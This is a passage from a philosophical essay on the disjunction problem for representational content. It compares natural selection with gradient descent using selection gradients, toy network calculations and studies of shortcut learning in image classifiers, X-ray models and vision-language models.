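Suppose body size and tail length have a correlation of 0.5, and the survivors are 0.4 standard deviations larger than average, with tails 0.2 standard deviations longer. The gradient is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.75 = 0.4 for body size and (0.2 − 0.2)/0.75 = 0 for tail length. In Sober's terms, there was selection of long tails but no selection for them.

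If the correlation is 1, P has no inverse and the formula divides by zero. Both differentials must then be equal, say 0.4 each, and gradients of 0.4 and 0 fit the data as well as 0 and 0.4 or 0.2 and 0.2. Sztepanacz and Houle's *Regularized regression can improve estimates of multivariate selection* notes that Lande and Arnold already stressed this limit. High correlations below 1 also make the gradients hard to estimate. With two traits, the variance of each estimated gradient grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), which is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 but about 50 at 0.99. Among the published studies that Sztepanacz and Houle examined, the average factor was 1.1 for four traits in great tits and 122.9 for several dozen biomedical traits in humans.

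Statisticians can still assign credit to each trait in such data. Ridge regression, for example, penalises large coefficients, and it would divide the credit equally between two perfectly correlated traits. But the equal division comes from the statistician's choice of penalty, which had no effect on which animals lived.

The method can also detect selection for a trait whose average is slightly lower among survivors. Holsinger (2017) reports in *Selection on multiple characters* that Arnold collected 94 bugs from the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, of which 39 were alive. The survivors' thoraxes were 0.06 standard deviations smaller than average, yet the gradient for thorax size was strongly positive, at 0.58. Bugs with large thoraxes tend to have large wings (the correlation is 0.71), and selection acted strongly against large wings, with a gradient of −0.74. Wings therefore contributed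 0.71 × −0.74, or about −0.53, to the thorax differential, which nearly cancelled the benefit of a large thorax.

A selection gradient is still only a statistical estimate. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, reviews forty years of such studies and the main criticism of them, that an unmeasured trait may be causing the differences in reproductive success. Males in good condition might grow long tails and also win more mates, without the tails influencing the females. To rule this out, biologists need experiments, such as the one in which Malte Andersson lengthened and shortened the tails of widowbirds.

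Svensson also describes a limitation that matters more for the frog. Sometimes one trait affects fitness only through another. For example, jaw shape might affect survival only by changing feeding rate. If feeding rate is in the analysis, the gradient for jaw shape can be zero even though jaw shape helped the animal survive. Similarly, the haemoglobin of Neander's antelopes helped them only by getting them to better pasture. So a zero gradient can belong to a trait that merely accompanies a useful one, like the long tail, or to an early link in a causal chain. The formula can help separate the heart's pumping from its thumping, but not the low and high contents of the frog's state, which are all links in one chain.

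### Sensitivities as traits

Wings and tails are traits of organisms, whereas the disjunction problem concerns properties of the things around an organism. To apply the formula to the frog's prey, one has to treat the frog's sensitivities as its traits. Suppose some frogs snap mainly because a thing is dark and others mainly because it moves. These two sensitivities can vary independently among frogs, even if the dark things in the pond are exactly the things that move. P then has an inverse, and both gradients might well be positive, since frogs of each kind get fed.

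The formula fails for a different reason with "fly" and "small dark moving thing". No frog has ever been sensitive to whether something is a fly except by being sensitive to how flies look. Frogs have therefore never differed in the supposed extra trait, sensitivity to flies apart from their looks, so there is nothing to estimate. The trait's row in P is all zeros, so P has no inverse here either.

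If two sensitivities serve the frogs equally well, the population may end up with either one or a mixture of both. The outcome may depend on which mutations arose first, how many resources each kind of detector takes to build, and luck. But there will still be a fact about what the frogs' visual systems respond to, and an experimenter could discover it by showing the frogs dark things that keep still and pale things that move.

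### One step of gradient descent

A network can end up depending on one of two coinciding cues in a similar way, and here one can follow the arithmetic from the start. Take a network with two inputs and no middle layers, whose output is

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The network answers "cow" if its output f is positive and "camel" if f is negative. The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The input x₁ = y represents the animal's shape and x₂ = 2y represents the colour of the ground, so every cow photograph has inputs (1, 2) and every camel photograph has inputs (−1, −2). Either cue alone is enough to classify all the photographs.

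The logistic loss, a common choice for such tasks, is

L = log(1 + e^(−yf)).

Its slope with respect to each weight is

∂L/∂wᵢ = −p·y·xᵢ, where p = 1/(1 + e^(yf)).

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the wrong label. It is 1/2 when f is 0 and shrinks towards 0 as the network becomes more confident in the right label. Gradient descent subtracts η times the slope, so it adds η·p·y·xᵢ to each weight. Since y² is always 1, y·xᵢ is 1 for the shape and 2 for the ground, whether the photograph shows a cow or a camel.

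Both weights start at 0, and we set η to 0.1. The first step adds 0.05 to w₁ and 0.10 to w₂. This makes yf equal to 0.05 + 2 × 0.10, or 0.25, so p falls to about 0.44, and the second step adds about 0.044 and 0.088. The factor p is the same for both weights at every step, so w₂ stays exactly twice w₁ throughout training.

The ground contributes 2w₂ = 4w₁ to the output and the shape contributes w₁, so the ground supplies 80% of the output. For a photograph of a cow on sand, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −2. The output is then w₁ − 4w₁ = −3w₁, and the network classifies the cow as a camel.

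The ground dominates only because its numbers are twice as large, not because it was a better guide than the animal in these photographs. The larger input also produced a larger weight, so the doubling counts twice. Halving those numbers before training would give an even split from the same photographs. The starting weights matter too. If w₁ had started at 1 and w₂ at 0, the shape would have outweighed the ground when the two conflicted early in training, until the steps had added a third to w₁ and two thirds to w₂.

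The two cues were perfectly correlated throughout training, yet training had a definite outcome. This is consistent with Lande and Arnold's formula failing at the same correlation. The formula fails because the covariance matrix has no inverse, so an observer cannot infer the causes from a record of which properties occurred together. But the trained weights are a further fact, not part of that record, and so is the wiring of a frog's visual system. When the coinciding properties are separable cues, there is therefore a fact about which of them the network or animal came to depend on.

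That fact may be messy. An output that depends 80% on the ground still depends partly on shape, and a critic could say that it responds to a weighted mixture of the two, which is close to "cow-shaped or on grass". Definite weights narrow the disjunction only if one cue ends up with nearly all the influence.

### The same input with different consequences

Gradient descent cannot tell apart properties that produce the same cue. Suppose some of the cows in the training photographs were fibreglass, and their pictures matched pictures of living cows pixel for pixel. Each update depends only on the inputs, the label, the current weights and the learning rate η, so a fibreglass cow's photograph labelled "cow" would produce exactly the same update as a living cow's. Two training runs that differed only in how many of the cows were alive would produce exactly the same weights, provided the random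 choices in training were also the same.

A different label would change the update. Suppose nine out of ten of these identical pictures are labelled "cow" and the tenth, which shows the fibreglass cow, is labelled "not a cow". The two kinds of update push the output in opposite directions, and they balance when the network gives "cow" a probability of 0.9. The labels therefore affect the network's confidence, but they cannot make it answer differently for the living cow and the fibreglass one, because it receives the same numbers in both cases.

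A frog that cannot see the difference between a fly and a pellet cannot snap at one and not the other, but the proportion of flies to pellets still affects which frogs do well. Likewise, if only one in ten of the orange round things Democritus met had been a peach, he would have lost 4 units by grabbing all ten instead of gaining 38, and selection would have favoured leaving such things alone.

Natural selection and gradient descent differ in what it takes for a hidden property to have any effect. A frog that swallows a pellet gets no food from it, whether or not anyone keeps a record. Whether a cow is fibreglass affects the cow network's weights only if somebody labels fibreglass cows differently, or if a reward depends on something the photograph leaves out. For example, a robot rewarded by the litre of milk would soon have a training history in which fibreglass cows made a difference.

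This gives the frog no advantage on Neander's theory, but it does on Millikan's, since nutrition has always been part of the frog's history of selection.

### Credit for weights and selection of whole animals

Gradient descent has a different kind of advantage in that it computes a separate correction for every weight, whereas natural selection acts on whole organisms. When an animal survives, all its genes survive with it, including the useless and harmful ones. A useless gene variant can spread because it sits close to a useful one on the same chromosome and offspring tend to inherit both. Biologists call this hitchhiking, and it can continue until the reshuffling of chromosomes in sexual reproduction separates the two variants.

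Traits can come along in the same way. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives the equation for two traits, in which the change in each from one generation to the next depends on both gradients. In matrix form it is

Δz = Gβ

where Δz is the list of changes in the traits' averages and G contains their genetic variances and covariances. Take the earlier gradients of 0.4 for body size and 0 for tail length, and suppose that each trait has a genetic variance of 0.5 and that the covariance is 0.25. In the next generation, average body size is 0.2 standard deviations greater and average tail length is 0.1 greater. Tails get longer every generation without any selection for long tails.

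Holsinger's notes give an estimate of how large this effect can be. Garter snakes from inland California have more body and tail vertebrae than those from the coast. Arnold estimated the genetic covariances from about a thousand offspring and used them to calculate the selection that would have produced the difference. He estimated that 49% of the difference in tail vertebrae came from selection on body vertebrae. The calculation assumes that selection caused the whole difference and that G stayed constant, and either assumption could be wrong.

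Gradient descent has an equation of the same form, Δw = −η∇L, where ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss and the single number η replaces the matrix G. In plain gradient descent, therefore, a weight with a slope of zero doesn't change, however much the other weights do.

A network can still give weight to a mere companion of a useful cue. Suppose that a network predicts a number from two cues, and that its loss is half the average squared error. The cues are measured in standard deviations and have a correlation of 0.5. Their covariances with the target are 0.4 and 0.2, the same figures as for body size and tail length. If the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes them in proportion to 0.4 and 0.2, so it follows the differentials, which cannot distinguish a useful trait from its companion.

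Later steps correct the mistake. The change in the second weight is η × (0.2 − 0.5w₁ − w₂), which turns negative once the first weight accounts for enough of the target. If the steps are small, the second weight rises to about 0.08 and then falls back towards 0, while the first goes to 0.4. These final weights are exactly the selection gradients from Lande and Arnold's formula, so training has in effect performed their regression. It does so only because the two cues sometimes differed in the training data, and only if training lasts long enough. If the correlation were 1, the second weight would never fall back. With covariances of 0.4 for each cue, training from zero would then leave both weights at 0.2, and training from other starting weights could leave them at other values.

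Separate corrections are also limited because the training program calculates a slope for each weight, not for each property. It finds how much the loss would fall if the connection from greenness were stronger, but there is no slope for grass as opposed to green paint. Each weight also affects the network's response to many inputs, so an update that helps with cows may change the response to golf courses, which were not in the training data. That change is a side effect, as the heart's thumping is a side effect of pumping blood.

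Natural selection is a reasonable thing to compare with gradient descent in the standard cases of the disjunction problem, which involve frogs and bacteria. A frog's tendency to snap at small dark things, for example, is mostly a product of evolution. Some would compare gradient descent with learning instead. *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), a question on the forum LessWrong, suggests that evolution resembles the choice of a network's design, starting weights and learning rule, while gradient descent resembles the learning that an animal does in its lifetime. This is a fair point about animals that learn a great deal. The octopus that learned to retreat from crabs assigned credit to particular synapses during its own life, without any selection among octopuses.

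### How one cue crowds out another

In the cow example, the shape kept a 20% share of the output. Larger networks often divide influence between cues far less evenly, partly because every update includes the factor p, which shrinks as the network gets its examples right. When yf reaches 5, p has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007, so each example changes the weights about 75 times less than at first. A cue that was slow to gain influence then has very little error left to reduce.

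*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this. In the paper's simplest setting, one cue is present in every example and a second in only some, and the common cue slows the learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) gave a more general definition in *Gradient Starvation*, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified model of a very wide network with two classes and two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. A "feature" in the proof is a mathematical direction calculated from the training data and the network's starting weights, and it need not match a recognisable property such as a colour or a shape.

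Their experiments use more familiar properties. In one, networks learn to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and each digit is coloured red or green. In training, each colour goes with one class 80% or 90% of the time, but in the test it goes with the other class 90% of the time. Networks trained in the ordinary way classified only 23.7% of the test images correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing, because they relied on colour. Networks that had never seen colour scored 73%, close to the maximum of 75% set by deliberate errors in the labels.

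Pezeshki and colleagues then changed the loss to penalise large outputs. This stops the network from becoming very confident based on one cue, which leaves some error for other cues to reduce. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. Both kinds of network scored 9.4% on coloured images with no digit, so both still used the colour when it was the only cue. But the networks trained with the penalty had also learned the shapes, which usually determined their answer when both cues were present. The 68.4% slightly overstates the method's accuracy, since this task lets researchers tune their methods on the test images.

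In the experiment, both kinds of network were trained on the same images and labels, but changing the loss was enough to change which cue a network came to depend on. The training images and labels therefore do not determine that cue on their own.

Adding layers makes the division of influence even more uneven. Suppose each cue in the cow example passes through two weights in a row, so that its overall weight is their product. The slope for each weight is then proportional to the other weight in the pair, so a cue that has gained some influence gains more faster, and an early lead grows. If all four weights start at 0.01 and the steps are small, the ground's overall weight reaches 1 when the shape's is still 0.01. The ground then supplies about 99.5% of the output, instead of 80%.

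Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that networks can rely on the simplest available cue alone. They measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes. One piece is enough if one class has positive values of the cue and the other negative, but the boundary needs four if the classes alternate in five bands along the scale.

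In one of their experiments, a network received 250 cues, one simple and 249 complex, each enough on its own to classify every example. To find out which cues the network used, they shuffled a cue's values among the examples so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling all 249 complex ones made no difference. Networks trained without the simple cue could reach 100% accuracy by using the complex ones, so the complex cues were not too hard to learn.

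The same happened with pictures that had a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other, always a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digits, although one of them classified 95.4% of the vehicles correctly when it was trained on the vehicles alone.

Networks could rely on the simple cue even when it was less accurate. Shah and colleagues combined a simple cue that allowed at most 95% accuracy with complex cues that each allowed 100%. Their networks used only the simple cue and got about 5% of new examples wrong. A search through different training settings did not change this.

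It is less clear how far these findings extend. Shah and colleagues built their datasets to contain cues of known simplicity, and conjectured that their findings apply more widely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes the reliance on such artificial data to the lack of a general definition of a feature, and gives a rigorous definition for networks with a single middle layer. All these results concern fairly small networks or image classifiers. They show that a network can rely on one cue and completely ignore the others, but not how often this happens in the much larger models now in use.

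Evolution probably has a similar tendency. If a frog already catches nearly all the flies within reach by responding to small dark moving things, it would gain little from a second, more elaborate detector, so selection for one would be weak. Selection might even act against a second detector, because it takes energy to build and run. When an advantage is small enough, chance can outweigh it. Gradient descent, by contrast, still makes a small correction when the slope is small, so a neglected cue may keep gaining influence very slowly.

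### Whether crowding out is selection for a cue

In Sober's sense, training selected for the simple cue. The networks trained on digits and vehicles succeeded because they responded to digits, not to vehicles. This is true even though they would have learned to respond to vehicles if the digits had been missing. Similarly, if someone drinks one of two glasses of water, the one she drank quenched her thirst, even though the other would have done so just as well.

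However, the loss did not favour digits over vehicles. Suppose that brown and grey would hide a moth equally well, but mutations that produce brown are a hundred times more common. Most populations of white moths would then turn brown. Selection would have favoured brown over white, but not brown over grey. Simplicity bias seems to work like the more common mutation. It helps to explain why a network came to depend on digits rather than vehicles, while the fall in the loss explains why depending on digits was better than depending on nothing. This is especially clear when the network depended on a cue that was right only 95% of the time, because the loss would have been lower if it had used the other cues.

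The vehicles would have served as well as the winning cue, even if the two cues competed. They arguably did compete, since in gradient starvation one cue's success deprives the other of correction. This resembles the competition between the kittens' eyes, and on Garson's theory it might help to give the winning connections a function. But a cue can win because it had a head start rather than because it served better.

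Whether this matters depends on the theory of content. On Neander's, if the cow network depends entirely on greenness, its signal cannot mean "cow", and we need not show that greenness was better than shape. Crowding out therefore removes a whole set of candidate contents, although the farmer would not have chosen the one that remains.

On Millikan's theory, crowding out has much less effect on what the signal means. Suppose the part of the network that uses the signal had the job of answering "cow" when there was a cow. Its success then required a cow, and greenness was just how the network detected one. The signal could therefore mean "cow" and be false when the network receives a picture of an empty lawn. This depends on whether success in training required being right about cows or only matching the labels.

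## How many properties coincide in a training set and in a habitat

The cow network could come to depend on greenness because every cow in its photographs stood on grass. If some had stood on beaches, a network that relied on greenness would have got those photographs wrong, and training would have reduced that reliance. This suggests an argument that networks have a worse disjunction problem than animals. Engineers train networks on narrow collections of examples, whereas animals evolve in habitats with far more variety. Narrow experience leaves more properties coextensive, so more contents fit the system's history.

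This argument has some merit, but each of its claims has exceptions. The claim that narrow experience leaves more properties coextensive is the easiest to check because it is partly arithmetic.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a network has to answer yes or no to inputs with ten features, each either present or absent. There are 2^10, or 1,024, kinds of input, and a rule gives one answer for each kind. If the training examples cover 1,000 kinds, a rule that fits them all can still give either answer for each of the other 24. So 2^24 rules, about 16.8 million, fit the training data perfectly.

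That number is alarming, but an organism's history leaves the same kind of gap. A frog's ancestors met only so many kinds of thing, and any rule that gives the right answers for those fits their history, whatever it gives for the rest. A frog's eye also sends the brain far more than ten yes-or-no signals, so the possible inputs its ancestors never received must vastly outnumber those they did. If the number of rules that fit the history measured how severe the problem is, the problem would be hopeless for both frogs and networks.

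It is a poor measure, though, because most of the 16.8 million rules consist of a sensible rule plus arbitrary exceptions, and hardly anyone would propose them as contents. If the candidates are instead the ten rules that answer yes exactly when one particular feature is present, four inputs can be enough to single out one rule. Four inputs allow 16 patterns of presence and absence, so each feature can have its own pattern, and the correct answers will match only one. But a training set with 512 kinds of input can still fail to separate two features if both are present or both are absent in every one.

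The four inputs are consistent with 2^1020 rules and the 512 inputs with 2^512, yet the four do more to determine which feature matters. So we learn little from the number of cases in a dataset or a lineage until we know which coincidences those cases break.

### The hospital as a sign of pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a coincidence of this sort in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana, training networks on some and testing them on others. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. One could therefore make a fair guess at the diagnosis from an image's source alone.

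The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both hospitals combined. Its AUC was lower on the Mount Sinai images alone (0.805) and on the NIH images alone (0.733), because the hospital can't help distinguish images that all come from the same one. On images from Indiana, its AUC was 0.815. Ranking the combined images by hospital alone gave 0.861.

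A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but there were many others. Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Their most useful experiment here kept the number of examples the same and changed only how strongly pneumonia coincided with hospital. Each set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of them had pneumonia. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because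 only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is what one would expect if the network had learned to recognise the hospital.

However, the hospital and the disease were never coextensive, since about two thirds of the Mount Sinai images had no pneumonia label. Training made the network sensitive to the hospital because this sensitivity lowered the loss, so in Sober's terms there was selection for it. The history here favours using the hospital as well as the lungs over using the lungs alone, so it does not favour two contents equally.

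### Fifty-six waterbirds on land

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset in which the type of bird usually matches the background, with a known number of exceptions. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of the landbirds had land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land.

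After standard training, their network classified every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images it was right 97.3% of the time on average, but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. So the network depended heavily on the background, although the rule "water means waterbird" fails on some of the training images. Presumably it handled the exceptions by memorising details of those pictures. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the images, the network classified only 7.1% of the training images in its worst combination correctly, which suggests that it learned the background first and the exceptions later.

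Another method concentrates training on whichever combination has the highest loss. After a single pass, its accuracy on the worst combination of new images was 86.0%, compared with 6.7% for ordinary training stopped at the same point. Both methods used the same images, but this one required someone to record each image's background so that the program could identify the combination with the highest loss.

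This complicates the claim that broader experience solves the problem. A few exceptions may be enough to refute a rule without being enough to stop a network from relying mainly on it. (Some of the errors may also have nothing to do with backgrounds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species in the dataset have the label "waterbird" when they should have the label "landbird".)

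### When the data leave a tie

Using the hospital as a cue improved predictions on the X-ray data, so one would expect any well-trained network to use it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, contrast this kind of failure with underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many networks that do equally well on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Underspecification is closer to the classic disjunction problem, because the data give no reason to prefer one of these networks to another.

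Their simplest example is forecasting an epidemic. At the start, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is how long that person stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 1.2 per day and D = 1 day. The early case counts look the same, so counting them more carefully would not reveal which disease it was. But the usual equations imply that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the second.

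Image networks that are about equally accurate on ordinary photographs can differ more on unusual ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random choices made in training. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Pairs of networks disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs of certain kinds of object, but on 50.9% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings.

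These results do not identify the properties that each network used, but an experiment with text comes closer to doing so. It started with five language models that differed only in the random choices of their first training. Each was then trained further, in 20 separate runs, to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting networks matched human judgements about equally well, but they differed in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between a network's associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The task did not determine how much a network should depend on gender, so that dependence varied with the random choices in training.

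### Large and varied training data

Most of these networks learned from data that are narrow by current standards. Fewer properties should coincide in more varied data, and there is some evidence that this is so. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes networks trained to distinguish dogs from cats in pictures where colour usually indicated the species. A network trained from scratch relied on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the species. But ImageNet contains dogs and cats, so the pretrained network had already learned to distinguish them from pictures in which colour indicated the species less reliably.

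Ties also become less serious without disappearing. D'Amour and colleagues took a larger network, already trained on a much bigger collection of images, and trained it further on ImageNet in 30 separate runs. Pairs of the resulting networks gave different labels to 9.4% of the ordinary photographs and 25.3% of the unusual ones. Both figures are much lower than those for the smaller networks, which is partly to be expected because all 30 runs started from the same trained network.

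Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, learn from still larger and more varied collections. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for misleading associations in these models by starting from their mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures wrong. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the errors that a misleading association might explain. For instance, a model might say it is raining because someone in a sunny picture is holding an umbrella.

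To check these explanations, they generated ten pictures with the suspect feature and ten without it for each question. They kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse when the feature was present. On the original pictures, all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing.

That result makes the models look worse than they are, because the questions came from a list of GPT-4o's errors. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test. OpenAI's o3 scored 50.0% on those that contained the misleading feature, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions. The study provides good evidence that varied training data do not remove all such associations, but it does not establish how common they are, because the 124 questions are about 1% of GPT-4o's errors and the strict selection may have excluded many genuine cases. Yang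 and colleagues did not trace the associations to particular training data. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Further training on generated pictures of exceptions to some of the associations raised a small model's accuracy on other associations from 35.2% to 78.4%. But its overall performance fell by 14%, which suggests that the associations had often led it to the right answer.

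More recent papers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes reliance on misleading features as "quite common" across machine-learning benchmarks. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) audits 194 models to find which design and training choices affect performance on the groups they handle worst. As its title indicates, it holds that increasing model size alone does not solve the problem.

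Some coincidences hold almost everywhere. Being a dog and having four legs almost always go together in photographs because they almost always go together in dogs. The coincidence is therefore not a defect in the collection, and adding more photographs of real dogs would hardly break it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) relies on artificial exceptions instead, asking models to count the legs of 91 kinds of animal in pictures that give each animal an extra leg.

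### What a habitat separates

Natural variation in a habitat separates many properties that might otherwise coincide. A fly looks brighter at noon than at dusk, and it contrasts differently with the sky than with mud. So no single pattern of light accompanies every fly, and a frog that responded to only one pattern would miss most of its meals.

Other animals create exceptions too. Many hoverflies have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp but no sting. A bird that avoids everything striped misses a safe meal whenever it avoids a hoverfly, so where hoverflies are common, selection can favour birds that notice finer differences. It also favours the hoverflies that birds find hardest to tell from wasps. The exceptions therefore tend to accumulate where birds are worst at telling the two apart. An ordinary dataset does not change in response to a network's weaknesses, although engineers can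 produce a similar effect by looking for a model's mistakes and training it on more examples like them. But meeting more hoverflies will not help a bird that cannot detect any difference between hoverflies and wasps.

The consequences of an exception matter as well as its frequency. Standard training weights every image equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land made up about 1.2% of the examples used to compute the loss. For an animal, one rare mistake can matter more than hundreds of common ones, as when a vervet monkey fails to notice an eagle. But if snapping at a speck of dirt does a frog almost no harm, there is little selection for telling specks from flies.

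Properties also coincide in habitats, as evolutionary traps show. In an evolutionary trap, a cue that used to guide an animal well misleads it after its surroundings change. Male jewel beetles in Australia, for example, try to mate with discarded beer bottles, which are brown and shiny with small bumps, like the females' wing cases. Before people left bottles about, a male that approached large, brown, shiny, bumpy things would nearly always have found a female. Similarly, newly hatched sea turtles normally find the sea by heading for the brighter horizon, but near a coastal road they may crawl towards the lights instead.

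The beetle is in a similar position to the X-ray network in Indiana. In both cases, a cue had been reliable until something new separated it from what it indicated. If the bottles reduce the males' reproduction enough, selection may eventually make males choosier, whereas the network will keep making the same mistakes until someone retrains it. This difference affects how long the mistakes last, but it does not settle what the beetle's state meant when the first male climbed onto a bottle.

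A training set can be at least as varied as a habitat. The X-rays and the pasted birds were narrow, but a large collection of pictures from the web is likely to contain beetles, bottles and even beetles on bottles. The beetle's ancestors had never encountered bottles. It is therefore doubtful that networks in general learn from narrower experience than animals do. A large network may have had more chances than a beetle to distinguish what a thing looks like from what kind of thing it is, even though its survival has never depended on avoiding mistakes.

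### Properties held together by a mechanism

The argument that networks fare worse also assumes that every coincidence adds another candidate content. Martínez rejects this assumption. He thinks the content is a structure that includes all the properties that coincided in a history, so a theory should not have to pick one of them. He developed this view in his doctoral thesis, *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology* (2010), and turned it into an explicit procedure in a later paper on indeterminacy.

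The procedure relies on the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds, in which some kinds are clusters of properties that usually occur together because a common mechanism keeps them together. Peaches are orange, round and nutritious and have a certain sort of DNA. These properties keep occurring together because peaches grow into trees that bear more peaches. Boyd says the clustering should not typically be "a statistical artifact".

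For Democritus, who grabs and eats orange round things, the procedure works as follows:

1. Start with the properties that explain why selection favoured his mechanism. These include being orange and round, which he can detect, and being nutritious, which is good for him.
2. Find what kept those properties together where his ancestors lived. In this case it was probably the reproduction of peaches.
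3. Add all the other properties that the same mechanism keeps together with them.

The result is the kind peach, so Democritus's state means that there is a peach nearby. If an experimenter offers him a cardboard orange, he misrepresents it as a peach. Starting from a different pair of properties, such as looking like a peach and being free of poison, should lead to the same kind. This solution is attractive because it avoids choosing between the low and high contents and gives one that most people would find plausible.

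Martínez's theory needs a way to choose the mechanism. If the whole earth were one self-regulating system, it would keep peaches together with the iron in the planet's core, and the iron would become part of the content. Martínez therefore selects the most specialised mechanism, the one whose cluster is contained in the cluster of every other candidate. He allows that there may sometimes be no such mechanism, in which case this part of the theory would need refining.

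The frog may be one of those cases. Frogs eat flies, beetles, moths and other prey, and each prey species has its own reproductive mechanism. Neither the cluster for flies nor the cluster for beetles contains the other. A broader mechanism, such as the common descent of insects, might explain enough of the frog's meals, but it would have to explain why small dark moving things are nutritious without bringing in every other property that insects share through descent. The proposal works best for an animal that eats only one kind of thing, as Democritus nearly does.

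### Whether accidents of collection count

At first sight, this proposal favours organisms. Natural selection usually takes many generations, and each generation meets new flies or new peaches. A coincidence with nothing to sustain it would probably not last long enough to shape a lineage. Martínez expects that, in the vast majority of cases, a mechanism in the world helps explain why the relevant properties kept recurring.

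A coincidence that lasts throughout training is much weaker evidence of a common mechanism than one that lasts throughout a long evolutionary history, because a training program can reuse the same examples. In the standard Waterbirds experiment, the program went through the 4,795 training images 300 times. Suppose that, by chance, every gull in those images had a cloud to its left. The network would be trained on that coincidence 300 times, even though nothing in the world kept gulls and clouds together.

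On Martínez's proposal, the gulls and clouds would not form a kind, so they could not give the network's state content. The state could still have content in some other way, since he offers his conditions as sufficient for content, not as necessary. But an organism's state would then be able to get content in a way that the network's state could not.

This advantage applies only to accidental coincidences, and many coincidences in datasets have causes. Cows stand on grass because they eat it, and people put up umbrellas because it is raining. At Mount Sinai, most of the X-rays came from portable machines, which staff used for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. If such patients are also more likely to have pneumonia, the link between the machine and the disease has a cause, even though doctors would not want a diagnosis to depend on it. Very large datasets may also contain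 fewer accidental coincidences than small ones, because a coincidence that recurs in pictures from many independent sources probably has a cause.

The pasted birds are a harder case. The researchers deliberately gave 95% of the waterbirds water backgrounds, so the pairing was not a statistical fluke. If their procedure counts as a mechanism that keeps the properties together, the network's state may represent the cluster it produced, namely waterbirds in a particular set of images, mostly with water behind them. That content is definite but not very credible, which is the adequacy problem again. If the procedure does not count, Martínez needs a reason to exclude it other than that people designed it, since a farmer's breeding programme also keeps properties together by design.

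He could say that the relevant mechanism is the birds' reproduction, which keeps feathers and beaks together but has no effect on the pasted backgrounds. But the label "waterbird" covers species such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, and no single species' reproduction explains all of them. Like the frog, the network has a history that includes many kinds of thing, each with its own mechanism, so anyone looking for a single mechanism may not find one for either.

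## Whether training selects for the world, the label or the text

On Millikan's theory, the frog's state R means that food is there because food had to be there for earlier frogs to get fed. Applying the theory to a network requires knowing what had to be true for the network to succeed in training. When engineers train a network to tell whether a photograph shows a fly, its weights change because its answers differ from labels stored in a file, and some of those labels may be wrong.

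Suppose the network has an internal state, S, that is usually strong for pictures of flies and raises the score for "fly". S might mean that there is a fly, that the picture has the label "fly", or that the input contains a certain pattern of pixels. The pixel pattern corresponds to the pattern of light on the frog's retina and is hard to accept as S's content for the same reason. The label has no obvious counterpart in the frog's case.

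### What a correction depends on

As with the fibreglass cows, once the picture and the label are fixed, what was in front of the camera makes no difference to the correction. A different label would push the network's answer the other way.

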